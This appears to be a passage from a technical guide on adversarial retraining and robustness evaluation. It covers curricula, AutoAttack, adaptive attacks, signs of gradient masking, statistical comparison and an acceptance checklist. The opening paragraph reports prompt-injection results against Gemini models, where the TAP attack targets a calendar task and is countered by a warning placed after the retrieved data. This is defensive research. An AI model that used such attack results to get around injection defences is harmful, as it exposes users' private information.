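In the hardest case, a simple external defence worked better than retraining. The defence placed the warning used to produce the training responses in the prompt, after the retrieved data. On the calendar task, it limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% with Gemini 2.5, compared with 94.6% for the retrained model alone. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

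Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training need not noticeably harm general abilities. As evidence, they report that one version of Gemini 2.5 scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, in line with other leading models. This score shows that the model remained competitive, but it doesn't rule out a small loss of ability or a tendency to ignore emailed instructions that the user wanted it to follow.

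### Easy-to-hard order

A direct test of order would train a language model twice on the same attacks, once from easy to hard and once shuffled. Neither Peng, Xhonneux, Shi and their colleagues nor the MixAT team ran this test, so the results above give no reason to prefer an easy-to-hard order. Gupta and colleagues come closest, but they put the hardest prompts first. They also compare the models halfway through the data, when the two had seen different prompts, so the effect of order can't be separated from the effect of selection.

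Outside safety training, *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to design neural networks and compared a curriculum with a random order of the same steps. The paper reports that the best scores were indistinguishable at three of five steps and clearly favored the curriculum at one. But the curriculum's lead at that step (0.322 to 0.258) is no larger than the random order's lead at one of the "indistinguishable" steps (0.387 to 0.322). Training in random order was less stable, and after one epoch none of the model's fifteen designs worked. This was a single run on a task without an attacker, so it is at most a hint that order affects stability more than the final result.

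A trainer could also raise the embedding limit during training, as in the warm-up schedules for images, but even the effect of a fixed limit is unclear. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that larger limits made the model more robust and less useful, but they report the reverse in their appendix.

Any comparison of training orders needs several runs, because robustness can vary with the random seed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains each model with three different seeds and reports the spread in results. It also optimizes three of its attacks from scratch against each model, which avoids favouring an order that happens to resist old attacks.

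## Measuring robustness, clean accuracy and the effect of order

Retraining can fix the recorded failures while leaving similar ones in place or creating new ones, so a repaired model needs several tests. Suppose a team has retrained the cone detector on scenes with orange vehicles, then tested the old and new versions on five sets of inputs. The figures are invented:

| Test inputs | Old detector | New detector |
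|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95% | 94% |
| The recorded failures | 0% | 98% |
| New scenes from the same family | 20% | 65% |
| Families held out of training | 25% | 27% |
| Scenes altered by an attack not used in training | 40% | 41% |

The old detector scores 0% on the recorded failures by definition, and the new one has trained on them, so its 98% mainly shows that the training ran properly. New scenes from the same family are a fairer test. The detector gained 45 points on these but still gets a third of them wrong. Its accuracy on held-out families and under the unfamiliar attack hardly changed, so the improvement is mostly limited to the family it trained on. That improvement may still justify losing a point of clean accuracy.

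The team should draw the new scenes from the description of the family, whether or not the old detector fails on them. This avoids the selection bias in the car-detector tests.

Each attack also has to be run again on the new model. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a network trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go. When KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker to the training data, the attacker's win rate fell substantially. The researchers then kept training the attacker, because the lower win rate did not measure how well KataGo would do against an opponent that adapts. They suspect that KataGo's retraining had removed some weaknesses and pushed attackers towards narrower exploits.

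### AutoAttack

For images under a norm constraint, the usual common test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the ordinary training loss for classifiers, takes 100 steps.
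- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again towards nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, only the network's outputs, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

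Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.

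The DLR loss deals with a different weakness of PGD. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its predictions, but it lowers the probability of the second class from 11% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow. For a correctly classified input, DLR is

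$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

where the z values are the scores in descending order. Here it equals −2/3 before and after the multiplication. Croce and Hein found the problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the scores by a constant.

Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy under ordinary PGD was 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss, using the PGD setting that most often worked best. Under Auto-PGD, the averages were 54.0% and 48.5%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore exposed about five more errors per 100 images, while the automatic step size exposed one or two more.

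The full AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 classifiers, and the drop was over 10 points for 13 of them. Even so, Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, so it needs at least four classes. A team with a two-class loan model has to substitute another loss.

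### Adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks can't take account of how a particular defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no restriction except the agreed limits. If the network rounds its inputs, the attack should search for changes that survive the rounding. If a filter rejects inconsistent loan records, the attack has to get past both the filter and the model. When the team changes the defence in response to a test, it needs a new adaptive attack, just as it needs a new test set after tuning on the old one.

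A defence may survive its designers' adaptive attack only because the attack was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Someone other than the defence's designer should therefore be given time to try to break it.

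When robustness is measured with several attacks, an input should count as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack fools the network on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 7. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on seven images, so robust accuracy is 30%.

### Signs that a defence only hides gradients

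Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the errors any rarer. Several results should raise suspicion:

- Most entries of the gradient are exactly zero, or dividing the network's scores by a constant changes its measured robust accuracy.
- An attack that only sees the outputs, such as Square Attack, finds errors that PGD misses. GAIRAT's lower accuracy under SPSA than under PGD-20 was a case of this.
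- A single large step does more damage than many small ones, or random changes do as well as the gradient.
- Accuracy rises when the perturbation limit does. A larger limit includes every change that the smaller one allowed, so the attack must have failed to find them.
- Accuracy stays above chance at a limit large enough to turn every image grey.

Each of these shows that the attack is too weak to measure the defence, though none proves that the defence is worthless. More steps may not help, because with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations. The team should instead change the loss function, the starting point or the type of attack.

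### Curricula under AutoAttack

Most curricula for adversarial training became known for their PGD results. The table shows each method's difference from standard training in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparisons.

| Method | Gain under PGD-20 | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly training, trained at 8/255 | +0.3 | — |
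| Friendly training, trained at 16/255 | +4.1 | — |
| Falling FOSC threshold | +2.9 | −2 to −4 |
| Probability-gap limit | — | +1.1 |
| Vulnerability-aware limits | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| MMA | +1.0 | −7.4 |

Friendly adversarial training appeared a month before AutoAttack, and Zhang and colleagues used PGD-20 and the Carlini–Wagner attack for their comparisons instead. Before relying on the larger gain, a team would need to train its own friendly and standard networks and run AutoAttack on both.

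Wang and colleagues reported a gain from the FOSC schedule under PGD-20, while Sitawarin and colleagues reported a loss under AutoAttack. Each group trained its own networks, so AutoAttack's greater strength may not explain the whole difference. Fakorede and colleagues measured the last two methods in the table under both attacks, which makes those rows easier to interpret.

Changing only the attack's loss lowered robust accuracy by about five points on average across the networks that Croce and Hein tested. Most of the PGD gains in the table are smaller than that, so PGD-20 cannot reliably rank these methods. Some later work reports results on the stronger AutoAttack alongside PGD, including *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), which uses a teacher network and a curriculum to steer which pixels may change.

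### Expected robustness

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the target limit are two points on a curve. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure of the whole curve, expected robustness, which is the mean accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Here ε_g is the target limit and Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at limit ε. In practice a team measures a few points and joins them with straight lines, which is the trapezoid rule. Suppose network A has these accuracies at limits from 0 to 4/255:

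| Limit (÷255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 65% | 50% | 38% | 28% |
| Network B | 60% | 56% | 52% | 48% | 42% |

The rule gives the two end points half the weight of the others, so the mean is (40 + 65 + 50 + 38 + 14) / 4 = 51.75% for A and (30 + 56 + 52 + 48 + 21) / 4 = 51.75% for B. But A is 20 percentage points more accurate on ordinary inputs, and B is 14 points more accurate against a full-strength attack. A team choosing between them needs the curve, because the average doesn't show this trade-off.

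Averaging also treats every perturbation size as equally likely. That may suit a team that doesn't know how large its attackers' changes will be, but an attacker who wants an error will use the whole limit. The choice of measure affects how effective Epsilon-Scheduling appears. At a target of 4/255, it raised expected robustness in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but raised robust accuracy at the target in only 21. With ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, expected robustness rose from 53.7% to 55.7% while robust accuracy at the target fell from 40.0% to 34.7%.

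### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample, so the accuracy measured on it has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the accuracy and n the number of images. Near 50%, this is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000. Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often test on the smaller number. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images for each of its models. On a sample of that size, a 95% interval around 50% runs from about 47% to 53%.

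Testing both networks on the same images gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples. Suppose that, on 1,000 images, the old network gets 50.0% right under attack and the new one 52.0%. With separate samples, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of 2.2 and could easily be due to chance. With shared images, the difference depends only on those that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new network alone is right on 50 images and the old one alone on 30, the standard error is about √80 / 1,000, or 0.9 points, and the difference is more than twice that. The team should save the result for every image, not just the total, so that it can make this comparison.

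A paired test compares two particular networks, so it can't show that one training method is better than another. Training again with a new random seed changes the initial weights or the order of the batches, which changes the result. If the standard deviation of robust accuracy between seeds is 0.5 points, the upper end of what Zhang and colleagues found over five runs, then three seeds per method give a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points on the difference. That is as large as several of the gains reported for curricula. The results of one-step training vary much more, so we would learn little about it from three seeds.

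Picking the best of many schedules inflates the reported result, because some schedules score well by chance. If a team tries 180 equally good schedules, runs each with three seeds and reports the best average, that average will be about 0.8 points too high at the same level of variation. The baseline should get the same number of attempts, and the final figures should come from images that were not used for selection.

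### Isolating the effect of order

Compared with training at the full perturbation limit throughout, raising the limit during training changes the order of the examples, lowers the average limit and adds variety. Any of these could explain a gain.

With a stored set of adversarial examples, the control is simple. The team trains on the same set from easy to hard, in shuffled order and from hard to easy. Fresh examples differ from run to run, so the trainer has to shuffle the settings of the attack instead. Take a 60-epoch run in which the limit rises in eight blocks of five epochs and then stays at 8/255 for the last 20. The controls differ only in the first 40 epochs:

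| Run | Limits in the eight blocks (÷255) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled | The same eight limits in random order | 4.5 |
| Falling | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.5 |
| Constant at the average | 4.5 throughout | 4.5 |
| Constant at the target | 8 throughout | 8 |

If the rising run beats the constant target but only matches the shuffled runs, its advantage comes from the mixture of limits or their lower average. If it also beats the shuffled and falling runs, the order itself has helped. The runs share the same final 20 epochs because the falling run would otherwise finish on the weakest attack and lose for that reason alone. More than one shuffle is needed because a single one might begin with small limits.

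The comparison of Epsilon-Scheduling with random limits was similar to the shuffled run in this design, so it is fairly direct evidence that order matters in fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on a hard task.

The team should also control for computation, especially when the curriculum varies the number of attack steps. If we count one forward-backward pair for each attack step and one for the weight update, sixty epochs with ten steps take 660 pairs per image. A curriculum that averages five steps takes only 360, so it could train for 110 epochs with the same computation. The team should compare the methods at equal epochs and at equal computation, because a curriculum can be worth using for its speed even if its final accuracy is no higher.

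All runs should use the same learning-rate schedule, or the team should tune the rate for each run with the same number of trials. Otherwise a method may score better just because its hardest examples came while the rate was still high. All runs should also use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, including any early stopping.

Some methods change which examples the network trains on, and this can affect the results regardless of the order. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves, for linear models and a general class of nonlinear ones, that training on hard instances generalizes worse than training on easy ones, and that the gap grows with the perturbation limit. A curriculum that spends more of its training on easy instances could therefore improve generalization even if it presented its examples in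 random order.

### When curricula help ordinary training

The most thorough test of order concerns ordinary training, without any attack. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored each training image by how consistently networks trained without it classified it correctly. They began training on part of the data and added the rest according to one of 180 pacing schedules. They ran each schedule with images added from easy to hard, from hard to easy and in random order, using three seeds for each order.

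They compared these 540 combinations with a baseline that had the same chance of benefiting from luck. For the baseline, they split 540 ordinary training runs into 180 groups of three and took the group with the best average. Many schedules looked better than the average of all the ordinary runs, but none, in any order, was significantly better than the best group on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

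This may be because networks already learn in a consistent order. Wu and colleagues recorded the point in training after which a network always classified each image correctly, and found that networks of the same type learned the images in similar orders. Showing easy images first led to much the same learning order as showing images at random. Only showing hard images first changed it markedly.

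Easy-first order did help when training was short or labels were wrong. In runs of one or five epochs, it beat both ordinary training and hard-first order, with a larger gain in the one-epoch run. With one epoch, a growing training set in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with less data. With 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels scrambled, easy-first order won by a wide margin. At 20% and 60%, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled images, so they worked more by filtering the data than by ordering it.

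Both situations occur in adversarial retraining, where fine-tuning runs are often short and some altered inputs have wrong labels. But these experiments fixed each image's difficulty in advance, which is impossible with newly generated adversarial examples. If wrong labels are the problem, checking them is more direct than postponing the mislabeled examples.

### Curriculum adversarial training as online learning

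Shi and Liu, in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2024), offer a theoretical reason why order should matter under attack. They borrow from online learning, which studies predictors that learn from data whose distribution changes over time. Here the changing data are the adversarial examples made at each update. For T updates, their bound on the final network's error under attack has roughly this form:

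$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{average training loss} \;+\; \frac{c}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,W(P_{t-1}, P_t) \;+\; \text{sampling terms}$$

P_t is the distribution of adversarial examples at update t, and c is a constant. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The sampling terms shrink with more images and updates. The bound is lower when the adversarial examples change little from one update to the next.

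Early in training, the model is unstable and its worst inputs change sharply between updates. A small limit reduces these changes, so Shi and Liu conclude that the limit should start small and grow as the model settles. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) uses the same argument to justify raising a separate limit for each class from zero. It bounds the distance between the worst inputs at two consecutive updates by the sum of the limits at those updates. Added up over a run, these bounds give nearly the same total whatever order the limits are used in, so the bound alone supports using smaller limits but not raising them during training.

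Because of the factor t in Shi and Liu's sum, the bound penalizes a late rise in the limit much more than an early one. In a run of 100 updates, moving every example outward by 4/255 at update 5 adds 0.2/255 to the weighted average, before the constant is applied. The same move at update 80 adds 3.2/255. A constant limit would add nothing to the average if the adversarial examples had already stopped moving.

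Shi and Liu compare the distance term for friendly and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Friendly training had the lower value with both networks on both datasets. This agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of order, because friendly training also makes smaller changes, and they did not run the same changes in shuffled order. The main experiments do not test whether a lower value goes with higher robust accuracy. The proof also assumes that the attack finds the worst permitted input, which friendly training is designed to avoid. They treat stopping early as setting a smaller limit, which is only approximately right in a deep network.

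### A comparison from reinforcement learning

In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) directly compared pacing rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained simulated robots to withstand changes in how the environment responds to their actions. Their limit, also written ε, caps how far the environment's dynamics may depart from normal, not how much an input may change.

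They compared a limit fixed at the target, a linear ramp from zero, random draws between zero and the target, and an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule moves the limit towards the target but holds it back when the estimated cost of robustness is high. These are the average rewards per episode with two learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, when the test varied each physical property by up to 10%:

| Robot and algorithm | Fixed | Linear ramp | Random | Adaptive |
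|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,517 | 1,167 | 1,717 | 2,339 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 477 | 896 | 642 | 2,015 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 132 | 147 | 144 | 216 |
| Hopper, PPO | 529 | 894 | 540 | 1,280 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 7,777 | 7,651 | 7,418 | 9,197 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 800 | 472 | 992 | 1,447 |
| Humanoid, DDPG | 166 | 136 | 108 | 276 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 815 | 1,067 | 1,217 | 993 |

The linear ramp beat random draws in five of the eight rows and the fixed limit in four, so a rising order did not reliably help. The adaptive rule came first in every row except the last. With five seeds, the uncertainty is often large. For the adaptive rule on Hopper with DDPG, the 95% interval is ±544 around a mean of 993.

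Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% for the adaptive rule. However, their update formula settles below the target whenever the estimated cost is above zero, so the adaptive agents may have trained with smaller limits overall. Training with a constant limit equal to the adaptive rule's average would show how much of the gain comes from pacing. For image or text models, the comparison is mainly a reason to include random draws as a control.

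### Acceptance checklist

Before a retrained model replaces the old one, the team should be able to confirm each of these points:

1. Clean accuracy, or usefulness and over-refusal for a language model, is within a tolerance that the team set before training.
2. The model handles new members of the repaired family, and earlier repairs still hold.
3. The team has reported results on held-out families, even if they did not improve.
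4. Every attack ran afresh against the new model at the target limit, and people or a reliable program checked the labels of the altered test inputs.
5. The tests included AutoAttack or its nearest equivalent for the task, an attack unlike those used in training, and an adaptive attack by somebody who did not build the defence. The score for each input is its worst result.
6. Accuracy falls as the limit grows, and the model shows none of the other signs of hidden gradients.
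7. The comparison with the old model uses the same inputs and gives the standard error.
8. If the team credits the training method, it has run several seeds and given the baseline equal tuning, computation and early stopping.
9. If it credits the order, the rising schedule has beaten shuffled versions of itself.
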